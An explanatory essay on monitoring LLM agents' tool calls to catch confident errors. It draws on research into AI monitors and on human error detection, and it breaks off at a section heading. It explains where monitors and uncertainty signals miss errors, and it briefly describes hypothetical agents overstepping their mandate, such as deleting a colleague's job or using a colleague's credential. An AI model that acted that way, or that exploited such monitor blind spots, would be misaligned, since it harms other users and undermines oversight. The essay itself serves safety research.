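# Separate monitor models for catching confident errors in the actions of LLM agents

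## What a monitor of agent actions is asked to catch

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text continues. An LLM agent is an LLM that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line, a file editor, a mailbox or a booking system. A mistake made through a tool can delete a file or send a message that nobody can take back. Some developers therefore add a monitor, a second model or a program that examines the agent's actions and can raise an alarm. If the agent hesitates before a bad action, the monitor can treat that as a warning sign. Confident errors are harder to catch. These are wrong actions that the agent rates as right or proposes without flagging any doubt.

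### Between proposal and execution

A monitor can check an action before it happens because the model inside an agent only writes text. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the loop. An application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. A proposed action is a tool call that the model has written but the application has not yet run.

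Many agent loops run each tool call as soon as it appears, as *Think Before You Act* (2026) points out. A monitor checks the call first. For Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic documents a hook (a slot for other code) that runs before a tool call executes and can block it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the general form as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. Suppose the world is in state *s* and the agent issues a tool call *t*. The monitor suspends the call and works out the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). A policy Π then maps *s′* to "allow" or "block". On "allow", the tool runs and *s′* becomes the actual state. On "block", the monitor discards *s′*, the world stays in *s*, and the agent gets feedback so that it can try something else. This method requires somebody to write down Δ and Π, which is hard to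 do for a request in ordinary English about a shared computer system. That difficulty is one reason developers use language models as monitors.

Designs differ in which actions they check and in who decides what to do about a flagged action. *Think Before You Act* checks only calls that change something and messages in which the agent gives up on the task. It returns a flagged call to the agent with an explanation. After a second flag, it directs the agent to answer the user instead, but if the agent writes the call a third time, the call runs unchecked. This prevents a mistaken monitor from blocking the work forever, but it also lets a wrong call through if the agent keeps repeating it. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) checks only actions on a predefined list of critical ones, such as clicking "buy now" in a web shop,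 and leaves the final judgement on a flagged action to the user.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three points at which an agent's actions can be checked. A check before anything runs can reject the whole plan, but it needs a complete plan, and agents often plan as they go. A check just before each action runs can stop that action, but it can't take into account actions the agent hasn't yet generated. A check after the run can use all the evidence, but it's too late to prevent anything.

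### One deletion, two versions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes that coding agent's permission system, includes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job". The agent queried the cluster of shared computers that runs people's jobs, picked the job whose name was the closest match, and tried to delete it.

The account includes no more detail, so suppose two jobs are running. The user's is `rank-eval-dana` and a colleague's is `ranker-eval`. The user's project is called "ranker", so the colleague's job is the closer match. The agent proposes to delete `ranker-eval`.

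If we return the agent to the moment before it wrote the deletion call and let it write again, it may write something different, because a language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text and normally draws from those probabilities. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) uses this variation to measure uncertainty by running the same agent on the same input several times and counting the distinct sequences of actions. We could do the same for the deletion with twenty samples.

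- In the split version, twelve samples delete `ranker-eval` and eight delete `rank-eval-dana`.
- In the unanimous version, all twenty delete `ranker-eval`.

In both versions, the agent sends the same call to the cluster and the colleague loses the same work. But in the split version, choosing the right job is a competing alternative, meaning another action to which the agent gives noticeable weight. Resampling will find that alternative in the split version but find no alternative in the unanimous one.

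Calling the agent "unsure" in the split version and "confident" in the unanimous one conflates three properties of an error. We observe these properties in different ways, and they don't always occur together.

In one sense, an error is confident if the agent doesn't flag doubt in what it writes. Alongside a call to cancel a job, the agent may write "Cancelling your job now" or "I think this one is yours". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines a confident error this way, as incorrect information that comes without appropriate qualification. An earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), compares the decisiveness of the wording with the model's intrinsic uncertainty, which it estimates from how well repeated answers agree. An agent may write "Cancelling your job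 now" whether its repeated attempts pick the same job or different ones, but the wording is mismatched with its uncertainty when they pick different ones.

Another measure of confidence is the agent's answer to a question such as "How likely is it that this is the right job?" The answer is new text written in response to a new prompt, so it can contradict the agent's original wording. An agent that flagged no doubt when it acted might give 60 per cent when asked. The answer can also be hard to reconcile with the samples. In the split version, where twelve of the twenty runs choose one job and eight choose the other, every run might rate its own choice at 97 per cent.

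An error can also be confident in the sense that the model produces no competing alternative. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error for question answering. An error is self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and *k* further random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. If any of the samples differ in meaning, the error is inconsistent. For actions, "the same meaning" has to be something like "the same effect". For example, a command that deletes `ranker-eval` by name and a command that deletes it by its number are the same action.

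A self-consistent error need not be a confident one. All twenty samples could pick the colleague's job and add "I think". The right action may also have had some chance of being chosen, even when the samples show "no competing alternative". If each draw has probability *p* of hitting the right job, then *k* draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 46 per cent for *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 15. Tan and colleagues take fifteen samples at a "temperature" of 0.5, a setting that favours outputs that are already likely. For a choice between two options at a single point in the text, this setting squares the odds, so 19 to 1 becomes 361 to 1, and fifteen draws then miss the less likely option 96 per cent of the time. Whether an error counts as self-consistent therefore depends partly on the number of samples and the temperature.

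### Wrong, or not allowed

So far, "wrong" has meant that the agent was doing the wrong task. The same deletion could also be wrong because nobody had authorised it.

Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes from overeager behaviour. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will touch, for example by assuming it owns a resource when it doesn't. In overeager behaviour, the agent understands the goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. The deletion of `ranker-eval`, as stipulated, is an honest mistake about ownership. Suppose instead that the agent reads the owner field, finds the colleague's name there, and deletes the job anyway because it is holding up the queue that the user's next job needs. The agent then has every fact right, so the deletion is overeager rather than an honest mistake.

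Either kind of error can also occur without the other. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies actions that fail silently, with a plausible but incorrect effect and no error message. An edit that the user asked for but that lands in the wrong function is one such failure, since the agent had permission to make the edit. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) includes the opposite case among its test scenarios. The user asks an agent to upload code, the server rejects the agent's own credential, and a colleague's valid credential sits in a nearby file. If the agent uses that credential, it uploads the right code but does so without permission to use the credential. Lim and Neo's grading model accordingly gives one score for how far an action went past the user's mandate and another for how serious the consequences were.

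A monitor can be good at one of these and poor at the other, because the evidence for each is in a different place. The user's messages show that the user never named a job, but finding out who owns `ranker-eval` requires the cluster's records. A monitor that reads only the conversation could object that the agent guessed, but it couldn't tell whether the guess was right. A program that looks up the owner would catch the mix-up, but it would also pass an agent that cancels the right job and also deletes the user's saved results, because the user owns those results. *Think Before You Act* divides the work roughly along this line, with ordinary code checking what the tool records can establish and a model answering questions about the conversation, such as whether the user requested the action.

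Whether an action counts as good or bad can depend on the standard used. Suppose the name match had happened to land on `rank-eval-dana`. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built test tasks that include job cancellations. Each task has an authorised set (the jobs that fit the ticket, the owner and the part of the cluster in the user's request) and a set the agent must preserve. If such a test put `rank-eval-dana` in the authorised set, the lucky deletion would be a good action. Anthropic's reason for blocking the deletion in the log was that the user may not have intended that specific target, and someone else could have owned it. That reason applies before anyone knows whether the guess was lucky, so an alarm on the lucky guess would be false by the test's standard but correct by Anthropic's. Fang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the user's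 task is clear and unambiguous, which "cancel my job" is not.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns against removing ambiguity in tests of agents by writing the permitted scope into the request. The agent then only has to match its actions against the text, so the test no longer measures whether it can infer the boundary. The same concern seems to apply to tests of monitors.

### Three ways to be separate

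The obvious remedy for an agent's error is a second opinion from a monitor. How useful that opinion is depends on whether the monitor has a different context, different weights or different evidence from the agent.

A monitor is separate in context when it reviews an action in a new conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model can rate a proposed action. It can propose and rate the action in the same reply, rate it in a later reply with the proposal shown as its own earlier turn, or rate it in a new conversation where a user presents the action for review. The model and the action can be the same in all three.

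A monitor that is separate in weights is a different model from the agent, with its own set of numbers learned in training. Two models with different weights may have different blind spots or the same ones. A shared error is one that the monitor would also make on the same case, and the monitor is likely to miss it.

A monitor is separate in evidence when it uses facts the agent did not use. In the example, that fact is the owner field of `ranker-eval`. The monitor needn't be a language model, because a few lines of code could make this check by comparing the job's owner with the user's name.

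These can occur in any combination. The agent's own model, restarted on a copy of the transcript, is separate only in context. A different model that reads the same transcript is separate in context and weights, but if the transcript contains only the names of the jobs, it too must judge by the names alone. An agent could also run the ownership check itself, partway through its own conversation, which would bring in new evidence without a second model.

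### Counting misses and false alarms

A monitor can fail by letting a bad action through or by flagging a good one. The miss rate is the share of bad actions that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good actions that it flags. (Papers usually call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate.) Suppose a monitor sorts 100 proposed actions, 10 of them bad, by how suspect they look:

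| Monitor's score | Bad actions | Good actions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 |
| Medium | 3 | 13 |
| Low | 1 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |

If the monitor raises an alarm only on "high", it misses 4 of the 10 bad actions, a miss rate of 40 per cent, and flags 2 of the 90 good ones, a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. Lowering the threshold to include "medium", without changing the monitor itself, cuts the miss rate to 10 per cent but raises the false-alarm rate to about 17 per cent.

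Which threshold is better depends on how bad each kind of failure is. Fang and colleagues weight misses and false alarms equally, though they grant that experts in the task would have to set realistic weights. With equal weights, the strict threshold is better, with 6 failures against 16. But if a colleague's lost job is ten times as bad as a needless interruption, the loose threshold is better, with a weighted total of 25 against 42.

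The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad action gets a more suspect score than a random good one, with ties counting half. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. Each of the 6 bad actions at "high" outscores 88 good ones and ties with 2, which adds 89 to the total, or 534 for all six. The 3 at "medium" add 81.5 each, or 244.5. The one at "low" only ties with 75 good actions and adds 37.5. The sum is 816, and 816/900 is about 0.91. A perfect monitor would reach 1, and chance is 0.5. Yona and colleagues give an example of a model at chance level, which is right 60 per cent of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Its confidence is exactly right on average but does not help identify the errors.

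None of these numbers depends on how common bad actions are, which makes monitors easier to compare but can mislead anyone who has to use one. In the table, the looser threshold raises 24 alarms, of which 9 are real. If both rates stay the same but only 10 actions in 10,000 are bad, the same monitor raises 1,674 alarms, of which 9 are real. The false-alarm rate also depends on which good actions are counted. Ji and colleagues leave out actions that only read, such as listing a directory. Including them would have lowered the false-alarm rate of a monitor that never flags such actions, without the monitor being any better.

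The mix of bad actions matters at least as much. Suppose six of the ten bad actions in the table are like the split deletion, four are like the unanimous one, and the strict threshold misses exactly those four. The miss rate is still 40 per cent and the AUROC still 0.91, but the monitor has caught all the errors that resampling the agent would have exposed and none of the others. Tan and colleagues guard against this by testing detectors on self-consistent and inconsistent errors separately.

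## How people detect their own errors, and which errors escape them

People often notice their own errors. Someone pressing one key for H and another for S as fast as possible will groan at a wrong press and can usually report it by pressing a third key. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) reviews experiments on this ability. In one, by Patrick Rabbitt, young adults reported 79 per cent of their errors when they had a second before the next stimulus, taking about 700 milliseconds to do so. When the next stimulus came 150 milliseconds after the error, they reported only 56 per cent. Correcting an error was much quicker, taking about 250 milliseconds on average, and some corrections in other experiments came within 20 milliseconds.

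Twenty milliseconds is too short for a person to detect an error, choose a correction and make it, so the right response must already have been under way when the finger hit the wrong key. Rabbitt and Vyas compared the process to a committee that announces a decision before all the votes are in and learns from the later votes that it was wrong. If so, people should correct more of their errors when they can look at the stimulus for longer, and Rabbitt and Vyas found that they did.

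### Conflict as a product

In 2001, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues set out the conflict-monitoring theory. It proposes that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, measures response conflict and passes the result to regions that direct attention. Response conflict is the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. Errors are likely when conflict is high, so it is a sensible trigger for more control.

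Much of the early evidence came from brain scans of people doing the flanker task, in which they press a key for the middle letter of a row and ignore its neighbours. People respond more slowly and make more errors on incongruent rows such as SSHSS, where the neighbours are assigned to a different key from the middle letter, than on rows such as HHHHH. Scans of a version with arrows showed more activity in the anterior cingulate for incongruent rows even when participants answered correctly, which is hard to explain if the region responds only to errors.

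The theory has a formula for conflict:

Conflict = −Σ *aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ*

Here *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* are the activations of two responses, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the connection between them, and the sum includes each pair of incompatible responses once. Incompatible responses inhibit each other, so *wᵢⱼ* is negative, and the minus sign in front of the sum makes conflict positive. With only two responses, conflict is the product of their activations and the strength of the inhibition.

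With a strength of 1, activations of 0.6 and 0.5 give a conflict of 0.30, while activations of 0.95 and 0.02 give 0.019. The first conflict is roughly sixteen times the second, although the total activation is about the same. (Yeung and colleagues normally use a strength of 3 in their model, which triples both values.) The formula does not include which response is correct, so conflict can be high before a correct response and close to zero after a wrong one.

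### From a slip to a signal

Yeung and colleagues extended the theory from difficult choices to error detection, using a small neural network that simulates the flanker task. Six units represent an H or an S in each of three positions, three represent attention to each position, and two represent the responses. Activation flows between the units, with random noise, in cycles that each stand for 16 milliseconds. The first response unit to reach a threshold determines the key press.

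Suppose the row is SHS, so the correct response is H. The flanking letters partly activate the S response, and noise may push it over the threshold before the middle letter has had its full effect, causing an error. The network continues to process the letters after the key press, and attention increasingly favours the middle one. The H response therefore becomes active while the S response is still active, and conflict, the product of the two activations, rises sharply. If H then crosses the threshold, the network also presses the correct key, without first detecting the error. After a correct response, further processing only strengthens the response already made, so nearly all the conflict on correct trials comes before the key press.

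Detecting an error this way depends on the stimulus containing the right answer. In *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, Shalgi and Deouell (2013) limit their account to such cases, using the psychologist James Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes. In a slip, the person has the information needed for the correct response but acts before using it properly, as in a typing error in a familiar word. In a mistake, the person's information or method is insufficient, as in a wrong guess at the spelling of an unfamiliar word, and it is still insufficient when they try to detect the mistake.

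The table gives invented activations for one error of each kind, with inhibition of strength 1.

| Moment | Wrong response | Right response | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, at the key press | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Slip, shortly afterwards | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Mistake, at the key press | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Mistake, shortly afterwards | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 |

A participant could make the mistake because they have the instructions backwards and believe that H goes with the S key. Looking at the H for longer then strengthens the wrong response. The correct response never becomes active, so the product of the two responses' activations stays at zero, and the participant becomes more committed to the error without any signal that something is wrong.

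The deletion of `ranker-eval` is a mistake in this sense if the agent has only the names of the jobs to go on. Reading the names again favours the colleague's job again. If we treat the shares of the twenty samples as rough stand-ins for activations, the split version has a conflict of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the unanimous version has a conflict of zero. (Semantic entropy, which measures how far a model's repeated samples spread over different meanings, is a machine counterpart with the same blind spot.)

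### Testing the theory against brain recordings

Researchers can compare the simulated conflict with the error-related negativity (ERN), a brain potential recorded at the scalp. The ERN begins around the time of a wrong response and peaks within about a tenth of a second. Yeung and colleagues proposed that it reflects the conflict that follows an error.

Two findings seemed to count against the idea that the ERN reflects conflict. Incongruent rows produce more conflict, so a similar potential should follow correct responses to them, but several experiments had found none. Errors on incongruent rows should also produce a larger ERN than errors on congruent ones, but an experiment by Scheffers and Coles had found the reverse.

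The simulations answer both objections by showing when the conflict occurs. On correct trials, the conflict is over by about the time of the response, so little remains to produce a potential afterwards. On error trials, it peaks 80 milliseconds after the response, close to the timing of the ERN. In the congruent row HHH, every letter supports the correct response, so after an error that response recovers faster than it does in SHS. It therefore overlaps more with the wrong response, which produces a larger signal.

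Other researchers had explained variations in the ERN by how much people care about errors or expect them. The ERN is larger when instructions stress accuracy over speed. The simulation reproduces this effect just by raising the response threshold and focusing attention more strongly on the middle letter, because the correct response then recovers faster. The ERN is smaller after errors on rare letters with misleading neighbours. Holroyd and Coles, whose participants were wrong on nearly 70 per cent of these trials, reasoned that people expected to fail. The simulated network does not predict its own errors, but it reproduces the pattern when biased towards the common letter and response, because the bias slows recovery towards the rare response.

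The last simulation, which bears most directly on confident errors, concerns the force of an error, measured as the peak activation of the wrong response. With the standard settings, the network corrected 63 per cent of its errors, and more forceful errors produced a smaller ERN. A strongly active wrong response inhibits the correct one and can prevent it from recovering. When Yeung and colleagues weakened the inhibition and sharpened attention so that the network corrected every error, more forceful errors produced a larger ERN, because the correct response was now always active and a stronger wrong response increased the product of the two activations. A forceful error therefore weakens the ERN when it keeps the correct response from becoming active.

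These simulations mostly explain results that were already known, although their parameters were set to match people's behaviour and not their brain recordings. A new prediction concerns correct trials. If the same brain region measures conflict before a correct response and after an error, it should produce similar potentials at those two times.

Sixteen students did the flanker task with arrows while 64 electrodes recorded their brain activity. They made errors on 18.7 per cent of incongruent trials and 2.1 per cent of congruent ones. The ERN peaked 56 milliseconds after an error. On correct trials, a potential called the N2 was larger when the arrows were incongruent, and this difference peaked 88 milliseconds before the response. The two peaks were 144 milliseconds apart, which exactly matches the nine cycles in the simulation. The estimated sources of the two potentials were 1.1 centimetres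 apart, within the usual variation of such estimates, and a single source halfway between them fitted both almost as well.

The match in timing is impressive because nobody had fitted the model to these recordings, but the simulated signals lasted too long. The ERN was also about twice as large as the N2 in the recordings, and the simulation did not reproduce this difference. We would also expect a shared source if one region did several related jobs, so the experiment supports the conflict theory without excluding other accounts of what that region does.

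### An alarm built from conflict

Conflict also has to help distinguish errors from correct responses. Yeung and colleagues tested this with a simple detector that adds up the conflict after each simulated response and signals an error if the total exceeds a threshold.

With the settings for careful responding, the detector caught 75 per cent of errors at one threshold and raised false alarms on 4.5 per cent of correct responses. The network made 90 errors in 1,000 trials, so the detector caught 68 errors and raised 41 false alarms, and only 62 per cent of its alarms were real. The false alarms were caused by leftover conflict from correct trials, which takes a few cycles to disappear.

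Delaying the start of the detector's count by six cycles, or 96 milliseconds, solved most of the problem. Under the neutral settings, the detector could then catch 92 per cent of errors, and more than 80 per cent of its alarms were real. Under the careful settings, it could catch 95 per cent of errors, and fewer than 3 per cent of its alarms were false. Rabbitt's participants had caught 80 to 95 per cent of their errors when given enough time, and 7 to 9 per cent of their reports were false. So a detector with no access to the correct answer can do about as well as people on this task.

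The 92 per cent figure is for a network that openly corrected only 63 per cent of its errors. The correct response often became active enough to create conflict without reaching the threshold for a key press. The detector missed the errors in which the wrong response continued to dominate.

These rates come from a task in which almost all errors are slips. The letters are plainly visible and the rule is simple, so people make errors because they rush. The same detector would detect a much smaller share of errors on harder questions that people often got wrong because they lacked knowledge. The signal also arrives after the key press, too late to prevent an action that takes effect at once.

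### Rival accounts of the signal

The conflict theory is one of several explanations of the ERN. When Yeung and colleagues wrote, the most common view was that the brain compares the response it has just made with the response it intended, and that the ERN reflects a mismatch between them. This is close to the conflict theory, since both require the brain to keep processing the stimulus to work out the correct response. But a mismatch detector finds errors by comparing responses, while a conflict monitor measures competition between responses, which also occurs on correct trials.

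Yeung and colleagues argue that the timing of the ERN favours the conflict theory over the mismatch theory. The ERN begins while the wrong response is still more active than the correct one. At that moment the brain's best estimate of the intended response is still the wrong one, so comparing it with the actual response should reveal no mismatch. Conflict can already occur, because it requires only some activation of the correct response. They acknowledge, however, that nobody had yet built a working model of the mismatch theory. A version that ran continuously and reacted to partial evidence might also fit the data, but it would be hard to distinguish from the conflict theory.

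Holroyd and Coles proposed a reinforcement-learning account of the ERN. In this account, the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, learn which combinations of stimulus and response lead to bad outcomes. When an outcome is worse than expected, they send a signal through the dopamine system to the anterior cingulate, which uses it to improve later choices. The ERN is the arrival of that signal. Unlike the conflict theory, this account explains why people show a similar potential when they learn from feedback that they were wrong, even if they made no overt response. However, it does not predict the activity on correct trials with high conflict.

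The two accounts could both be right about different stages. In their simulation of the flanker task, Holroyd and Coles gave their model the accuracy of each response as an outside input, so the simulation doesn't explain how the brain obtains that information. Conflict could supply it when the correct response becomes active, and feedback could supply it otherwise.

### Errors people would bet on

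None of this shows that the ERN makes people aware of their errors. In a task that required quick eye movements away from a target, participants often looked towards it first, corrected themselves and never noticed the error. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that the ERN was as large after these unnoticed errors as after noticed ones. That fits the conflict theory well, since a quick correction activates both responses, but it also suggests that people can remain unaware of an error despite a large error signal.

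Later experiments gave conflicting results. By 2013, according to Shalgi and Deouell, eleven studies had found no reliable difference in the ERN between noticed and unnoticed errors, while six had found a larger ERN after noticed ones. The conflict may be partly due to how participants reported their errors. Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* that many studies asked participants to press a button only when they noticed an error. Someone who half suspects an error may not bother to press the button, or may run out of time, and the experimenter then counts the error as unnoticed.

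Shalgi and Deouell had addressed this problem in an earlier experiment with bets. After each response, participants judged whether they were right or wrong and then bet money on that judgement. A high bet on "right" after a wrong response identifies a confident error much better than the absence of a report does. After these confident errors, the ERN was no larger than the small negativity that follows correct responses. It was large when participants knew they had erred and bet high on it, and intermediate in size when they bet low.

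The result helps to reconcile the earlier studies. If participants report only errors they are sure of, the "unnoticed" group will include many errors they suspected, and the average ERN for that group will be high. Studies with different participants or instructions would then get different results. But this explanation is incomplete, because when other researchers used rewards to make people report errors more or less readily, the ERN after reported errors did not change as Shalgi and Deouell's account predicts.

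The bets don't show why the signal was missing. Shalgi and Deouell consider their findings compatible with all three accounts. Under the conflict account, they read the confident errors as cases where the wrong response alone dominated, which would match the low-conflict row for a mistake in the table above. The missing signal may also have caused the participants' confidence, rather than the reverse. Either way, a monitor that relied on the ERN would have caught the errors that people already suspected and missed those where they were confident they had responded correctly.

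Taking more time to respond doesn't necessarily help people detect their errors. In *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, Steinhauser and Yeung (2012) asked eighteen people to judge which of two speckled boxes was brighter, under high or low pressure to respond quickly. Participants detected their errors less well under low pressure. Earlier simulations suggest that this is because, when a person waits for more evidence before responding, the evidence for the wrong answer has a larger lead by the time they choose it, so the evidence for the correct answer needs longer to catch up.

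This seems to contradict the larger ERN under accuracy instructions in the flanker task. But participants in that task could focus harder on the middle letter, which helps the correct response recover, while the boxes had no distracting neighbours to ignore. Extra time helps people detect an error if it brings in better information, but makes the error harder to detect if it only strengthens the evidence for the wrong answer.

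### Knowing an answer is wrong without knowing the right one

In the conflict theory, the correct response must become at least partly active before an error can produce a signal. People can sometimes detect an error without this. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) used a flanker task with three keys in which the middle letter always required a different key from its neighbours. Participants knew this rule, so they knew that pressing the neighbours' key was always an error. In a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter from the start. Participants who pressed the neighbours' key in these trials could work out that they were wrong, but could not tell which of the other two keys was right.

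Of the 33 participants, 21 detected these errors consistently. Those 21 reported 82 per cent of them, close to the 84 per cent they reported when the middle letter was visible. When they pressed one of the other keys, which gave them an even chance of being right, they answered "unsure" 93 per cent of the time. Their judgements thus followed the evidence they had quite closely.

Their brain recordings showed no ERN after the detected errors. The signal after these errors differed from the signal after correct responses by 0.08 microvolts, well within the noise, compared with 1.25 microvolts when the middle letter was visible. The recordings did show the error positivity, a later potential that arises between 200 and 500 milliseconds after an error and that many researchers link to awareness.

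The absence of the ERN is less certain than the behaviour. There are no correct responses to an invisible letter, so Dumsky and colleagues compared the errors with correct responses to a letter shown for 133 milliseconds. When compared with correct responses to a letter shown for 250 milliseconds, the errors did show a small negative difference of 0.55 microvolts, which the researchers attribute to a difference between the two sets of correct trials. The ERN with the invisible letter was also not reliably smaller than with the 133-millisecond display, and a direct test of whether the two potentials behaved differently across conditions fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.054). Still, the participants' reports show that people can recognise an error without having the correct answer, so conflict with the correct answer can't be the only source of error awareness.

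Steinhauser and Yeung treat error awareness as a second decision, in which the brain accumulates evidence that an error has occurred until the evidence reaches a criterion. That evidence can come from conflict, but also from other sources, such as a rule about which responses are never right. In their account, the error positivity reflects the accumulated evidence. When they made participants in an earlier experiment more reluctant to report errors, the participants reported fewer, but the average error positivity over all errors stayed the same, as it should if it reflects the evidence and not the decision. Steinhauser and Yeung say less about what the evidence consists of in any particular task. In one comparison they describe, a model that used signs of an internal correction fitted people's reports much better than one that used conflict.

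Dumsky and colleagues left twelve participants out of the main analysis. These participants had received the same rule as the others and detected errors about as well when the middle letter was visible, but they reported less than 40 per cent of their errors when it was invisible. Dumsky and colleagues suggest that they either failed to notice that they had followed the neighbouring letters or ignored what this implied. People can therefore have the evidence for an error and still miss it if they don't apply that evidence to the response they have just made.

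The ownership check on `ranker-eval` works the same way. It can show that the deletion is wrong without identifying the job the user meant, and without the agent proposing an alternative.

### Conflict detection and trained classifiers

The brain's conflict detector resembles a probe in some ways. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. A developer records the activations from many cases, labels each case as correct or wrong, and trains the probe to tell them apart. Both mechanisms use internal activity instead of the finished output, and both produce a number that can trigger an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Neither needs the correct answer at the time of use.

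Conflict is a fixed product of activations, so it can be computed without any examples of errors. A probe learns whatever pattern separates the labelled errors from the rest, which may have nothing to do with competing responses. This makes probes more like the rival theories. In Holroyd and Coles's account, the brain learns from outcomes which combinations of stimulus and response are bad, much as a probe learns from labels. The accumulation account is also similar, since it allows several kinds of evidence to count towards one decision.

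The commonest kind of probe can't even compute conflict from the two response activations alone. A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds them up. Suppose it has to rank four cases by their conflict, with inhibition of strength 1:

- activations 0.6 and 0.6, with a conflict of 0.36
- activations 0.3 and 0.3, with a conflict of 0.09
- activations 0.9 and 0, with no conflict
- activations 0 and 0.9, with no conflict

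No pair of weights can produce this ranking, because the weights must have a positive sum to put the first case above the second and a negative sum to put the second above both of the others. A probe on a large network may avoid this limit, because the network may already have computed something like the product in one of its many other activations. The probe would then only be reading a measure of conflict that the network had already computed.

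Probes may have an advantage on confident errors because they can learn patterns other than conflict. An agent's activations might differ between a well-founded choice and an ill-founded one even if the agent would make each choice consistently. A conflict detector would find no conflict in either case, but a probe could learn the difference if its training examples included such errors.

That advantage is limited by the information the agent has. Suppose the agent has the same conversation on two clusters with the same job names, but `ranker-eval` belongs to the user on one and to a colleague on the other. If the agent deletes the job without looking up the owner, it has received identical text in both cases, so its activations are identical apart from numerical noise, and any probe gives both deletions the same score. Like a monitor that reads only the conversation, the probe can flag the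 guess but can't tell whether the guess was right.

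## Why an agent's own uncertainty misses its confident errors

Measuring an agent's own uncertainty takes fewer resources than any other way of looking for its errors, since it needs no second model and no new facts. Researchers have mainly tried five signals: the probabilities a model gives to the text it writes, the confidence it states, the probability it gives to its answer being true, the spread of its repeated samples, and its internal activations. These signals can work well on errors where the model's answers vary, but they work much less well on errors it repeats every time, and one does no better than chance on those.

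### Five signals from one model

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A detector can average the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities over an answer and treat a low average as a warning. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But the probabilities depend on wording as well as substance, so a right answer in unusual wording can get a lower average than a wrong answer in familiar wording.

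P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an alternative to asking the model to state its confidence as a number. The detector prompts the model to label its own answer to a question as true or false, then reads the probability the model assigns to "true".

Semantic entropy uses repeated samples. The detector groups the samples by meaning, works out the share *pᵢ* of samples in each group, and calculates

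*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

If ten samples split six to four between two groups, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367, or 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two groups. If all ten samples agree, the single group has a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. Like the formula for response conflict, this one doesn't take into account which answer is correct, so ten identical samples score 0 whether they are right or wrong.

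Probes, the classifiers from the previous section, are the only one of the five that must learn from labelled errors.

### Errors that repeat

Tan and colleagues tested four of these signals, all except stated confidence, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. To tell self-consistent errors from inconsistent ones, they had a separate language model judge whether the original answer and its 15 extra samples all implied one another.

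Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of errors as models get larger.

To compare the detectors, they built two test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. All the errors in one set were self-consistent, and all those in the other were inconsistent. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

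| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the three untrained signals on inconsistent errors but the worst on self-consistent ones. The pattern is similar for the other models. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scores 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

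This collapse follows partly from the definition. Suppose every self-consistent error has an entropy of exactly 0. It can then never look more suspect than a right answer, and can only tie with right answers that also score 0. Ties count half, so the AUROC is half the share of right answers that score 0. An AUROC of 0.46 would mean that 92 per cent of the right answers were unanimous too. (Two of the eight results are slightly above 0.5, which this reasoning rules out, perhaps because the detector used ten samples and the sorting used fifteen.)

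The definition doesn't force P(True) or the probes to fail, so their results are more informative. On self-consistent errors, P(True) scores between 0.53 and 0.75 across the eight tests. Probes score 0.75 to 0.86 when trained on the same set of questions, and 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on the other set. A model's activations can therefore contain some evidence of an error that the model repeats every time. But training a probe requires a developer to collect and label such errors, and some of what the probe learns doesn't carry over from trivia to science.

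### Reading the answer with another model

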